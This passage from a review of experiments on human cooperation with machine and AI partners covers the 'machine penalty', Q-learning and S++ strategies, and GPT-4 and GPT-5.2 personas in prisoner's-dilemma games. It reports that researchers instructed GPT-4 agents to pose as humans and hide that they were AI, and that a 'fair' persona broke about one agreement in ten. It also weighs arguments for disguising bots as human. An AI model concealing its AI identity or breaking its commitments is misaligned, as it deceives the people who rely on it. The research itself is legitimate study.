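Programs and people generally cooperated more when the reward was higher or the game was likely to last longer. But people cooperated more than the programs in all 12 versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was largest at δ = 0.75 and R = 40, where many people cooperated but the programs almost never did. The risk of cooperating there was about the same as in the first example, since cooperating is the better choice if the partner has at least a 27% chance of playing grim trigger rather than always defect.

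Kasberger and colleagues suggest that people bring a lifetime of experience with cooperation to the laboratory, while the programs start with none. More exploration helped the programs cooperate only where cooperation was already attractive. When the researchers raised the expected number of random visits to each entry in the table from 20 to 1,000, the programs cooperated slightly more than people at δ = 0.95 with R = 40 or 48, but at δ = 0.9 and R = 40 the programs' cooperation fell from 39% to about 20%.

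In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024), people played online against learning algorithms that either imitated human play or maximised profit. People's cooperation depended on which kind they faced. A theoretical threshold for when cooperation should occur predicted their choices better against the profit-maximising algorithms than against the imitating ones.

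### Different rules for cooperating

Where cooperation was common, people sustained it mainly with tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The programs hardly ever learned grim trigger when they trained with a single partner. Some learned tit-for-tat, and many learned win-stay, lose-shift, which people almost never used.

Win-stay, lose-shift recovers quickly from mistakes. Suppose two players who follow it are cooperating, and one defects by mistake. The defector gets the highest payoff and defects again, while the other gets the lowest and switches to defection. Both now do badly, so both switch back, and cooperation resumes after a single round of mutual defection. Two tit-for-tat players would go on defecting in turn after the same mistake. However, a partner who always defects can exploit win-stay, lose-shift in every second round.

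One round of mutual defection is also a mild punishment. With the payoffs used by Kasberger and colleagues, a player who defects once on purpose gets 50 points and then 25, or 75 over two rounds. Two rounds of cooperation would bring 80 points if R = 40, but only 64 if R = 32. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore cannot deter defection at R = 32, however long the game is likely to last. Kasberger and colleagues describe it as an equilibrium at R = 32 and δ = 0.95, and find it surprising that 92% of the programs that explored the most always defected there. By this calculation, and by the condition in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, it is not an equilibrium at those values, which makes the result less surprising.

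Many programs also learned a rule that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift, under which a program cooperates only after both players have defected. Two programs using this rule alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate in half of the rounds. Either could earn more by defecting when the other returns to cooperation. The rule can arise when both programs try cooperation at about the same time after a long run of mutual defection. Both then get R instead of 25 points, which reinforces cooperating after mutual defection, but they still defect after every other outcome. At R = 48, the rule became so common that the programs cooperated less at δ = 0.95 than at δ = 0.9.

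### Whether a learned disposition lasts

A strategic disposition has to be stable, so a program that keeps learning may not have one. The Q-learning programs were stable when Kasberger and colleagues measured their cooperation, but only because they had stopped learning by then. The same code, with the same payoffs, produced the strategy win-stay, lose-shift in some runs and constant defection in others.

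Training partners mattered too. Kasberger and colleagues also trained the programs in groups of ten, with a new partner for each game. The win-shift, lose-shift rule disappeared, and grim trigger became the main cooperative rule. Cooperation stayed below 10% in all but two of the 12 versions. Part of the change may be due to the longer training that larger groups need. Either way, a firm that knows only that its purchasing software uses Q-learning cannot tell whether the software will cooperate again after a short delivery.

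S++ changes its moves during a game, but in a predictable way. It may exploit one partner, cooperate with another and yield to a third, depending on how each responds. With all of them, it begins with high aspirations and lowers them only after poor results. Cooperation usually continues once it is established. These tendencies come from the code and meet the definition of a disposition, even though no single memory-one strategy describes them. A researcher who counted S++'s choices over a whole game could easily mix an early attempt at exploitation with later cooperation and infer a rule that the program never followed.

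People also learn during experiments, but perhaps in a narrower way. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, assume that experience changes only how people play the first round of each game, and that their later choices depend on the outcome of the previous round. This simple model predicted cooperation in new data at least as well as more complicated ones. If it is roughly right, people's responses to a defection stay fairly stable, while their willingness to cooperate in the first round changes. A Q-learning program, by contrast, can revise its response to any outcome for as long as it keeps learning.

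A supplier's early months with a learning program matter more than they would with a fixed one. If the program tries paying late and the supplier keeps sending full crates, the program learns that it can pay late without receiving less.

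## What changes when people know the partner is a machine

Crandall and colleagues did not tell their participants whether S# or a person was on the other side. The machine penalty is the amount by which people cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine than with a human one. A firm that tells its suppliers that a program handles its orders may get less cooperation than if it gave the program a human name.

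The penalty could have several causes. People may expect a machine to defect, and defect to protect themselves. Or they may expect it to cooperate but feel no duty to reciprocate, or no guilt about exploiting it. How to reduce the penalty depends on the cause. A supplier who expects a program to pay late needs evidence that it pays on time. But the same evidence could make a supplier who sees nothing wrong with cheating a program more likely to do so, because it shows that the program is easy to cheat.

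The penalty is hard to measure, because if people cooperate less with a program than with a person, the program may simply have played badly. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing people who know their partners are human with people who wrongly believe their human partners are machines. This requires lying to participants, which experimental economists usually avoid.

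### Separating the label from the behaviour

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) independently varied whether the partner was a person or a machine and which of the two participants were told it was. The 698 participants, recruited online in the United States and Canada, each played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with either another person or the algorithm S++. Of those facing a person, 170 knew it and 180 believed they faced a bot. Of those facing S++, 188 knew it and 160 believed they faced a person.

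People cooperated in 46% of their choices with bots and 41% with humans. Cooperation between people declined over the game, while cooperation with S++ stayed steady. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less with a bot when they knew it was a bot than when they took it for a person. They cooperated more with the disguised bot than with a real person, but less with the disclosed one. By the end of the game, the disclosed bot had caught up with real people, but only because cooperation between people had fallen so far.

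The label made no statistically significant difference to cooperation in the first round. It did in the second, where its estimated effect was about half that of seeing the partner cooperate in round 1. If people had mainly expected bots to defect, the difference should have been clear from the first round, although the experiment could have missed a small one. People who thought they faced a bot cooperated less whether the partner had cooperated or defected, so they seem to have been less willing both to reciprocate cooperation and to forgive defection.

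Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also gave 190 other people honest advice, telling them that their partner was a bot and that data suggested people do better if they treat the bot as a human. These people behaved much like those who had received no advice. The advice was plausible, since people who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more. But one sentence before a game is a weak intervention, and the result doesn't show whether people disbelieved the advice or ignored it.

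The penalty also changed how the bot played. S++ began with an aspiration level of 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and the level fell when people defected. A lower level makes S++ less likely to seek full mutual cooperation.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that cooperation fell further when people knew they were playing a bot. It stayed much higher in simulated games between two copies of S++, so the ten-point gap probably combines people's reluctance to cooperate with the program's response to it. Using human partners throughout, as Makovi and colleagues recommend, doesn't completely solve this problem, because human partners also respond to being treated worse.

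### Expecting cooperation and exploiting it

Single-round games avoid this feedback. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with five games, nearly all played once. Participants were told whether their partner was an anonymous person or an AI agent, and in most games were asked what they expected the partner to do. The AI's choices reproduced those of people in the same game, so it was as cooperative as a typical human partner.

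In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or leave the decision to the second player. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The table shows the results for this game and three others, with human partners first and AI partners second.

| Game and role | Expected the partner to cooperate | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|
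| Trust, first player | 56%, 55% | 74%, 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79%, 83% | 75%, 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59%, 52% | 49%, 36% |
| Chicken | 67%, 70% | 69%, 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78%, 79% | 86%, 80% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant. The clearest evidence comes from the second player in the Trust game, who already knows that the partner has cooperated and so takes no risk by cooperating. This player gives up 30 points by cooperating, and the partner gains 70. On points alone, that makes sense only for someone who values a partner's point at least about 0.43 times as much as their own. Three quarters of people cooperated with a stranger, but only a third did so with an AI.

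The gap disappeared or shrank where cooperating served people's own interests. The first player in the Trust game gains by cooperating if the second player does too. So does a player in the Stag Hunt, where both players get 100 points if they cooperate, a defector gets a safe 50, and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. The Stag Hunt also tests whether people just want to beat machines. Few people defected against a cooperative AI, which would have put them ahead by 50 points to 0 but earned them 50 points less than cooperating.

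The results for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken are less secure. Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and obtained p-values of 0.028 and 0.025. Two-tailed tests would have put both at or slightly above the usual 5% threshold. When they repeated the Trust game and Chicken during the COVID-19 pandemic, with different descriptions of the AI, people again exploited the AI in the Trust game but cooperated more than before in Chicken. Karpus and colleagues attribute the increase partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution.

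The ninth experiment used a new game called Reciprocity, in which the second player could help the first only by taking a risk that offered no chance of extra gain, so the help was unmistakably kind. 43% of first players returned a human partner's kindness, and 22% returned an AI's. Those who exploited the AI felt significantly less guilty than those who exploited a person. Only about 50 people in each group reached this decision, and they reported their guilt after making it. Those who exploited the AI may have done so because they expected to feel less guilt, or they may have felt less guilt because they thought they owed it nothing.

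Karpus and colleagues suggest why people might feel no duty. A person who cooperates gives up a chance to gain, and the other player can repay that sacrifice. A machine that cooperates may seem only to be doing what somebody programmed it to do, which leaves nothing to repay. They did not test this idea. Yasseri and colleagues also describe reciprocity with machines as involving unequal obligations, in which people expect cooperation without feeling bound to return it.

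A simpler explanation is that a machine has no use for money. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans* project reviewed the instructions of more than 160 experiments on cooperation with machines and found that what happens to the machine's earnings differs drastically. Some experimenters pay them to a person, some to nobody, and some don't tell participants what happens to them. Who receives the money probably matters, but it cannot explain everything. In the repeated Trust game, half of the participants knew that the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it. According to *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people made choices that lowered payoffs when facing an AI in all five games tested. In some cases, a person had delegated the decision to the AI.

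### Country and gender

Nearly all of this evidence came from Western countries until Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares their results with the American ones in the table above. Among second players in the Trust game, 66% of the Japanese participants cooperated with a person and 56% with an AI, compared with 75% and 34% in the United States. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41% of the Japanese participants cooperated with a person and 42% with an AI.

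On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a person averaged 1.5. This fits the idea that guilt restrains exploitation, but it is only a correlation. The Japanese participants may have cared more about their reputation or been more inclined to imagine a person who would benefit from the AI's points.

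The study can't rule out a machine penalty in Japan. Across both games, 69% of the relevant Japanese participants cooperated with people and 61% with AI, and the experiment had only a 23% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. There is stronger evidence that the penalty is smaller in Japan than in the United States, but it comes mainly from the Trust game.

In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people play a prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI and as female, male, non-binary or of no gender. Across all gender labels, people cooperated 50.7% of the time with humans and 47.8% with AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

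People's motives for defecting differed more than their cooperation rates did. They expected their partner to cooperate in 29.9% of their defections against humans and 41.1% of those against AI. As a share of all choices, exploitation (defecting while expecting cooperation) therefore rose from about 15% with humans to 21% with AI, while defection by people who expected their partner to defect fell from about 35% to 31%. These changes partly cancelled out, so cooperation rates alone might have suggested that people treated both partners alike.

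The partner's labelled gender affected cooperation more than whether the partner was an AI. People cooperated with 58.6% of partners labelled female and 39.7% of those labelled male, and the order was the same for human and AI partners. When people defected against male partners, it was mostly because they expected those partners to defect. Exploitation was most common against female AI partners. Women cooperated about equally with humans (52.9%) and AI (51.9%), while men cooperated more with humans (47.9%) than with AI (42.7%). A company that gives its assistant a woman's name may gain some cooperation but also attract more exploitation.

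### Machines that always give way

In an earlier example, always cooperate could do as well as grim trigger if the person cared even a little about the machine's owner. The machine penalty makes this less likely, because people may care less about a machine's losses.

In their 2025 study, Karpus and colleagues illustrate this with two cars that meet where a broken-down truck has narrowed the road. If both slow down, they can pass each other safely. If one pushes on, it saves time and the other has to brake hard. If both push on, both have to stop. An automated car that always slows down follows the strategy "always cooperate". A driver who would feel bad about forcing another person to brake may not mind doing it to a machine, which also can't respond with an angry look.

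Tit-for-tat is little help here, because the same two drivers seldom meet twice. But thousands of cars may run the same software, so drivers can learn what it does by meeting different cars. A maker could program its cars to hold their place when it is safe, but not to threaten a collision. In their 2021 study, Karpus and colleagues warn that publicly promising benevolent AI could make people more willing to exploit it. They add that machines that learn from these encounters may end up cooperating less, much as S++ lowered its aspirations.

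It is uncertain how well games played for a dollar or two predict driving behavior. If the results do carry over, Karpus and colleagues expect automated taxis to catch on in Tokyo before New York.

### Letting a bot pass as human

The disguised bot in the 2019 experiment avoided the penalty, so a company might be tempted to disguise its own bots. In 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a telephone assistant that booked tables and appointments in a realistic voice, with "um" and "ah". Critics called it deceitful, and Google then said Duplex would identify itself.

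Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues take the case for disguising bots seriously but do not endorse it. They argue that the decision belongs to the people who deal with the machines, who might accept some deception in return for better cooperation. A bot cannot ask for permission at the start of a conversation without revealing that it is a bot, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance. The closest precedent they offer is the blind audition, in which musicians play for an orchestra's jury from behind a screen.

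They also explain where the comparison fails. Blind auditions protect musicians from unfair treatment, but a machine doesn't have the same claim to fairness. The screen therefore serves both efficiency and justice, while disguising a bot improves efficiency but may harm people's dignity. The jury also knows that there is a screen, and the screen helps it choose well. But a person who mistakes an extortionate program for a human loses information that might help them respond. Karpus and colleagues add that if anyone might be a bot, people could start to treat real humans worse.

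Some laws already restrict passing off a machine as a person. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for this requirement and exempts certain systems used against crime. A narrower California law, in force since 2019, bans using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. An operator who discloses the bot is not liable.

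A business that used a disguised bot with European customers would probably break the first rule. Neither rule requires an operator to disclose the bot's strategy, so a supplier may learn that a program handles the orders, which can trigger the penalty, but not that it punishes short deliveries, which would give the supplier a reason to cooperate.

### Remedies without disguise

Designers have tried giving machines eyes, emotional expressions and human bodies, but Makovi and colleagues describe these features as not very effective. They tested rewards and punishments instead, with 1,988 people in the United States. Each participant belonged to a group of four and received 20 tokens in each of 20 rounds. The researchers multiplied the tokens that members put into a common pool by 1.6 and divided the result equally, so each token returned only 0.4 to its contributor but 1.6 to the group as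 a whole.

Makovi and colleagues told some participants that the other three players were machines, although all the players were human. In some versions, participants could pay 4 tokens to give another player 12 or take 12 away from them. The table shows how much less people contributed when they believed their partners were machines.

| What participants could see and do | Machine penalty, tokens per round (95% confidence interval) |
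|---|---|
| See the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See contributions and give rewards | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See contributions and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See contributions and do either | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions whether the supposed partner was a human or a machine, and the gap remained. When people could use both rewards and punishments, the researchers no longer found a clear gap. Makovi and colleagues say it was "eliminated", which is a little too strong because the interval still allows for a gap of up to 2.3 tokens.

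The gap can also narrow because people cooperate less with humans. People who thought their partners were machines contributed 1.8 tokens more when both tools were available than in the versions that offered only one. People who knew their partners were human contributed 1 token less, though this may be due to chance. If the drop was real, it accounts for about a third of the narrowing.

Participants used only 2% to 4% of their opportunities to punish, so the possibility of punishment probably mattered more than the punishments themselves. When only rewards were available, people who had received two or three from supposed machines often contributed less in the next round, as if to see whether the rewards would continue. They did not do this when punishment was also possible. Makovi and colleagues noticed the pattern only after looking at the data, so it needs a new test.

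An operator could use this remedy while openly labelling every machine. The experiment does not show that the remedy would work with real machines, since people gave all the rewards and punishments. Other honest remedies change how the machine behaves. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports success with language models given a fair persona, and Anwar and Georgalos tested conversation.

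### Where the penalty is strong and where it is missing

The largest gap in these experiments, 41 percentage points, occurred when Americans could safely exploit an AI that had already cooperated. Anwar and Georgalos conclude from earlier research that the penalty is clearest in single-round games without communication. Repetition alone does not remove the penalty, which remained over 50 rounds in the 2019 experiment.

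People may cooperate more with a machine that keeps its promises. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60% to 80% of people proposed, promised and chose cooperation when their partner, human or AI, proposed cooperation and kept its word.

The penalty may also be absent in mixed groups. Makovi and colleagues told some participants that only one or two of their three partners were machines, and these participants contributed as much as those in all-human groups. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that when people received only anonymous feedback about the group as a whole, the group's behaviour predicted their cooperation but the partners' labels did not. Holding back in such groups also harms other people, so guilt and duty still apply.

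Telling people that their partner is a machine can even increase cooperation. It did so with the extortionate program in Wang and colleagues' 500-round games, although those participants also learned that the program's strategy was fixed.

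## Selfish, helpful and fair language-model partners

A designer can change how a language model treats its partners by rewriting a few sentences of its instructions. Because the model itself stays the same, a change in people's responses has more to do with its disposition than its abilities. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) used this method with OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, later revised as *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*.

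### One model with three personas

The participants were 1,152 students in three Chinese cities. Each played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new anonymous partner in every round. Before choosing, each player sent two messages to the other. If both cooperated, each got 70 points, and if both defected, each got 40. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the other player got 10.

No pair met twice, so no partner could retaliate. Defecting always paid more, by 10 points against a cooperator and 30 against a defector.

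Half of the participants knew from the start whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines". The others knew only that a partner could be either. In each half, 144 people played with humans and 144 with each of three versions of GPT-4, which differed only in persona:

| Persona | What the instructions asked for |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Maximise its own payoff, ignore the partner's payoff and feelings, and neither help nor compete |
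| Cooperative | Maximise the partner's payoff as well as its own, and care about the partner's feelings |
| Fair | Maximise its own payoff, but also value fairness and the partner's payoff and feelings, with more weight on its own |

All three versions also had to work out the payoffs, pick an ideal pair of moves, write a message to persuade the partner, and review the messages and earlier results before choosing. The instructions told the model to act as a human and hide that it was an AI, even when the participants' screens labelled it as a machine. They did not tell it to cooperate or keep its promises.

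### Cooperation with each persona

The table covers the participants who knew what their partners were. The gap is how much less they cooperated than people did with other people. The effect size is that gap divided by the spread between individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. "Agreed" is the share of conversations that ended in an agreement to cooperate.

| Partner | Gap, percentage points (95% interval) | Effect size | Agreed | Agreements people broke | Agreements partners broke |
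|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | – | 75.5% | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| Fair agent | 3.8 (−5.4 to 13.1) | 0.11 | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% |
| Cooperative agent | 16.9 (7.6 to 26.1) | 0.52 | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% |
| Selfish agent | 26.5 (17.3 to 35.8) | 0.97 | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% |

People cooperated at least about 41% of the time with humans, 38% with fair agents, 26% with cooperative agents and 17% with selfish ones. These minimums come from multiplying how often people made an agreement by how often they kept it. The true rates are a little higher, because some people cooperated without an agreement.

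Only the fair agents drew cooperation statistically indistinguishable from cooperation between people. Cooperation with selfish agents was understandably low, since they broke most of their agreements. But people also broke more than two thirds of their agreements with the cooperative agents, which never broke one. Distrust can't explain this, since participants rated the trustworthiness of cooperative agents at 2.4 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.5 for fair agents and −0.6 for other people. Many apparently expected the cooperative agent to keep its word and took the extra 10 points, even though the agent lost 60 as a result. Karpus and colleagues found the same kind of exploitation in the Trust game.

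### Whether the penalty really disappeared

Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. The interval for fair agents runs up to 13.1 points, so it includes the ten-point machine penalty that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues measured. To claim equality, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest gap they would ignore, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. With a limit of five points, they would need roughly 500 people per group instead of 144, even if the true gap were zero.

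Two differences that offset each other produced this near-equality. People made more agreements with fair agents than with other people, but they broke 57% of their agreements with the agents, compared with 45% of those with people. Some of the reluctance to cooperate with machines therefore remained, but the fair agents made up for it by getting more people to agree.

Another weakness is that the groups came from different places. The fair-agent sessions with disclosed partners took place in Xi'an and the other disclosed sessions in Kunming. In one of the two fair-agent sessions, participants were 25 years old on average and 78% were women, while in the Kunming sessions the average age was between 20 and 22 and about half were women. The students in Xi'an may already have been more or less cooperative than those in Kunming.

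For participants who did not know their partners' identity, the sessions with humans and with fair agents both took place in Xi'an, a day apart. The gap between these sessions was 2.2 points, with an interval from −7.5 to 11.9. The choice of city is therefore less likely to have produced the result, although this comparison provides little evidence about partners whom people know to be machines.

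These participants also treated the cooperative agents better. The gap between cooperative agents and humans was 6.3 points instead of 16.9, and the gap between cooperative and fair agents was 4.1 points, which could be due to chance. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* describes the key results as unchanged, which is true for the fair agents but less accurate for the cooperative ones. A partner that always cooperates may do badly mainly when people know for certain that it is a machine. But the sessions with cooperative agents in this half took place in a third city, Taiyuan, so location could again explain the difference.

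### Did broken promises help?

The researchers propose that fair agents succeeded because they resembled people. A fair agent was willing to cooperate but ready to withdraw if it expected to lose out, and it broke about one agreement in ten. People's cooperation first rose and then fell as their partners broke agreements more often, and it was highest when breaches were occasional.

That curve combines three personas. Cooperative agents never broke their promises, most fair agents broke about 10% of them, and most selfish agents broke about 70%. The researchers never varied promise-breaking on its own, so anything else that sets the fair agents apart, including what they wrote to their partners, would produce the same peak.

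People also had more to gain by defecting against a fair agent than against a cooperative one. After an agreement with a cooperative agent, defecting earned a person 10 points more than cooperating. After an agreement with a fair agent, it earned 11.9 points more on average, because the agent sometimes broke the agreement and left a cooperating person with only 10 points. If these occasional breaches made people more cooperative, they did so despite the payoffs.

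Participants can't have seen many breaches either. With ten partners each, they made an average of 8.75 agreements with fair agents and saw 0.84 of them broken. If breaches fell at random, about four in ten participants never saw one. A single breach may still have taught the others that these agents didn't simply serve them, but that is a lot to learn from one event.

The researchers' other explanation is a social norm. After the last round, they paid participants a bonus for correctly guessing how often other participants had cooperated. People who had played with fair agents gave higher guesses than any other group, including those who had played with humans, and these guesses predicted people's own cooperation better than any other answer in the survey. But because the question came at the end, the guesses could be a result of people's own cooperation rather than a cause of it, since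 someone who has just cooperated nine times may assume that others did too.

The guesses also did not raise cooperation as much with machines as with people. Among participants who gave similar guesses, those with human partners cooperated at least as much as those with fair agents. People who expected others to treat the agent well did not always feel obliged to do the same.

Perceived intelligence deserves more attention than the researchers give it. Participants rated the intelligence of cooperative agents at −0.1, compared with 0.5 for fair agents and about 0.6 for both selfish agents and humans. In the groups with agents, people who rated their partners as more intelligent cooperated more, while ratings of trustworthiness had no clear link to cooperation. People may see a partner who always gives way as foolish and therefore acceptable to cheat. But the link between perceived intelligence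 and cooperation is also a correlation, and people who cheated may have lowered their opinion of their partner afterwards.

The personas changed the agents' messages as well as their moves, so it is hard to tell which of these influenced people. Better writing alone can't explain the result, because participants rated the cooperative agents' messages as clearer and more courteous than the fair agents'. The content may matter more, since a message from an agent that openly looks after its own interests probably reads differently from a message from one that only tries to help. A follow-up experiment could separate the two effects by pairing the fair agent's messages with moves that always honour agreements, and the cooperative agent's messages with moves that honour nine in ten agreements.

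The same persona can also lead to different behavior in different models. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and had copies of each model play each other. Fair agents sometimes broke agreements with all four models, least often with GPT-4 and most often with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No people took part in those simulations, and companies have since replaced all four models. A firm that used the fair persona with a current model would need to measure how often the agent keeps agreements.

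### Conversation with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos studied partners who stay together. Their 234 participants played seven repeated games with δ = 0.8, and the AI partner had the same instructions throughout. The four groups differed in their chance to talk, and one group had a different partner. The participants without chat, described earlier, formed one of these groups.

| Partner and chat | People | Cooperated in the first round of a game | Cooperated in all rounds |
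|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 58% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before each game | 72 | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | 89% | 85% |
| Human, chat before every round | 54 | 83% | 76% |

With GPT-5.2 as the partner, a single conversation before the game produced nearly all of chat's effect on cooperation. In Dvorak and Fehrler's earlier experiment with human pairs, by contrast, talking before every round raised cooperation by another 11 points over talking once. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use later conversations to repair a relationship after a defection, and that GPT-5.2 rarely gave them a reason to. When cooperation broke down, the person had defected first in 99.6% of cases without chat, 82% with one chat per game and 95% with chat before every round.

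People cooperated 8.4 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person when they could talk before every round (p = 0.051), and the difference shrank to 3 points in the last three games. These figures show no sign of a machine penalty. However, the participants who chatted with the AI were in Lancaster, while those with human partners were in Birmingham. Participants also had 120 seconds to chat with the AI but only 40 with a person, to allow for delays in the AI's replies. Either difference could account for a few points. The group without chat was also in Birmingham, but it is implausible that two groups of British students would differ enough to produce the 35-point effect of conversation.

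The experiment also does not show that conversation removed a penalty. No human pairs played without chat, so the size of the penalty without conversation is unknown. Dvorak and Fehrler's study can't supply the missing comparison. Its human pairs cooperated in only 26% of rounds without communication, far less than people did with GPT-5.2, but they saw each other's moves through signals that were wrong 10% of the time, which makes cooperation riskier.

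### What strategies people used

Anwar and Georgalos estimated people's strategies by strategy frequency estimation, with the same six candidate rules as for GPT-5.2.

| Strategy | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, chat before each game | GPT-5.2, chat before every round | Human, chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
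| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| T2 (two rounds of punishment) | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |

The drop in constant defection, from 40% to 6% or less, is the firmest result, because that strategy can be told apart from the others even when everyone else cooperates. The comparison between the last two columns is less certain. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people reciprocate with a human and cooperate unconditionally with the AI. The fall in tit-for-tat is statistically clear (p = 0.001), but the rise in unconditional cooperation is less so (p = 0.062).

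GPT-5.2 so rarely defected first that a person ready to retaliate would look like an unconditional cooperator. Rounds after a defection made up 28.5% of play with a human but only 16% with the AI, so participants may have been equally ready to retaliate in both groups. Scripting the AI to defect in a few games would show whether they were.

### Promises and threats

GPT-5.2 and its partners talked very differently. The table shows the share of chats in which each speaker made a promise, threatened to punish defection, or stated a rule for the whole game, such as tit-for-tat.

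| Speaker | Promise | Threat | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, chat before each game | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| Person talking to GPT-5.2, chat before each game | 39% | 11% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 99% | 64% | 80% |
| Person talking to GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 27% | 2% | 3% |
| Person talking to a person, chat before every round | 45% | 0% | 3% |

People talking to each other were brief, with a median of two words, and still cooperated at a high rate. They reasoned about payoffs in 5.5% of their messages, compared with 14% when people talked to the AI before every round. Anwar and Georgalos warn against concluding from this that people think harder when they face a machine. The AI wrote long strategic messages, and people may have replied in the same style.

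According to the study's abstract, participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats. The underlying figures combine statements by people and GPT-5.2, and most came from GPT-5.2. When a speaker had offered to cooperate if the other did, and that condition was met, the speaker cooperated 94% of the time with one chat per game and 98% with chat before every round. When a speaker had threatened punishment and the partner had just defected, the speaker defected in 50% of 108 cases. But with chat before every round, GPT-5.2 made about 544 of the 558 threats, so the finding about threats mostly describes the model, which often threatened and then cooperated anyway.

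It may be wrong to call these threats bluffs. Suppose a person defects, and the AI replies that it will cooperate this time but will defect if the person defects again. If the AI then cooperates, it has done what it said, but researchers who checked only whether it defected after a threat would count this as a failure. They would have to sort the transcripts by which defection each threat referred to.

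There is little evidence on whether people keep their own promises to the AI. With chat before every round, only 26 cases had people stating a rule that the researchers could check, and people followed the rule in 22 of them. The data on human pairs are better. People who had just made a promise to another person cooperated 85% of the time, compared with 78% for those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. When nearly everyone in a group cooperates, a promise adds little information about who will cooperate.

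### New partners and lasting ones

In the Chinese experiment, participants broke most of their agreements with every kind of agent, even those that never broke one. In the British experiment, participants who could talk to GPT-5.2 cooperated with it about 85% of the time. The main reason for the difference is probably that the Chinese participants met each partner only once, while the British participants kept the same partner for several rounds, though the experiments also differed in country, model and payoffs.

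When people have a new partner each time, they always earn more by breaking an agreement. No message can change that, so only conscience gives them a reason to keep it, and people seem to feel less guilty when the victim is a machine. When the partner stays the same, a message can usefully reveal its strategy. GPT-5.2 told people in about half of its chats that it would play tit-for-tat. A person who believes this expects to earn more by cooperating than by always defecting, and so has a reason to cooperate even if they feel nothing for a machine.

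When no machine takes part, people also cooperate more with a fixed partner than with a changing one. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, people cooperated in 56.1% of their choices with a fixed human partner and in 28.5% when the partner kept changing.

Conversation probably helped the British participants by letting them know what their partner would do, which made cooperating look like the sensible choice. Anwar and Georgalos also think conversation works mainly by helping people coordinate. They mention a theory from social psychology that discussion helps because people feel bound by what they have promised, and they take their data to show that this holds for promises to a machine. But if a promise to a machine were binding in itself, the Chinese participants would have kept more of theirs.

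The distinction between conditional and unconditional cooperation matters differently in the two settings. GPT-5.2 cooperated conditionally, so people who defected faced consequences in the next round. The fair agents were conditional in character, but a student who cheated one never met it again. Their advantage over cooperative agents, if real, therefore came from how they seemed rather than what they could do in return. Makovi and colleagues found a clearer benefit from consequences when people could both reward and punish.

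Other studies fit this account loosely. Anwar and Georgalos report that Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov (2025) found that communication also raises cooperation with language models in single-round games, so it must do more than announce a strategy for later rounds. Anwar and Georgalos also cite Bogliacino and colleagues (2023), who found that AI-generated promises were more frequent than human ones but individually less credible, and that overall trust was about the same.

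Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, describes games in which an AI makes decisions on a person's behalf. People cooperated less when they knew that an AI was deciding, but behaved normally when they were unsure. These findings closely match those of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* and are probably not separate evidence.

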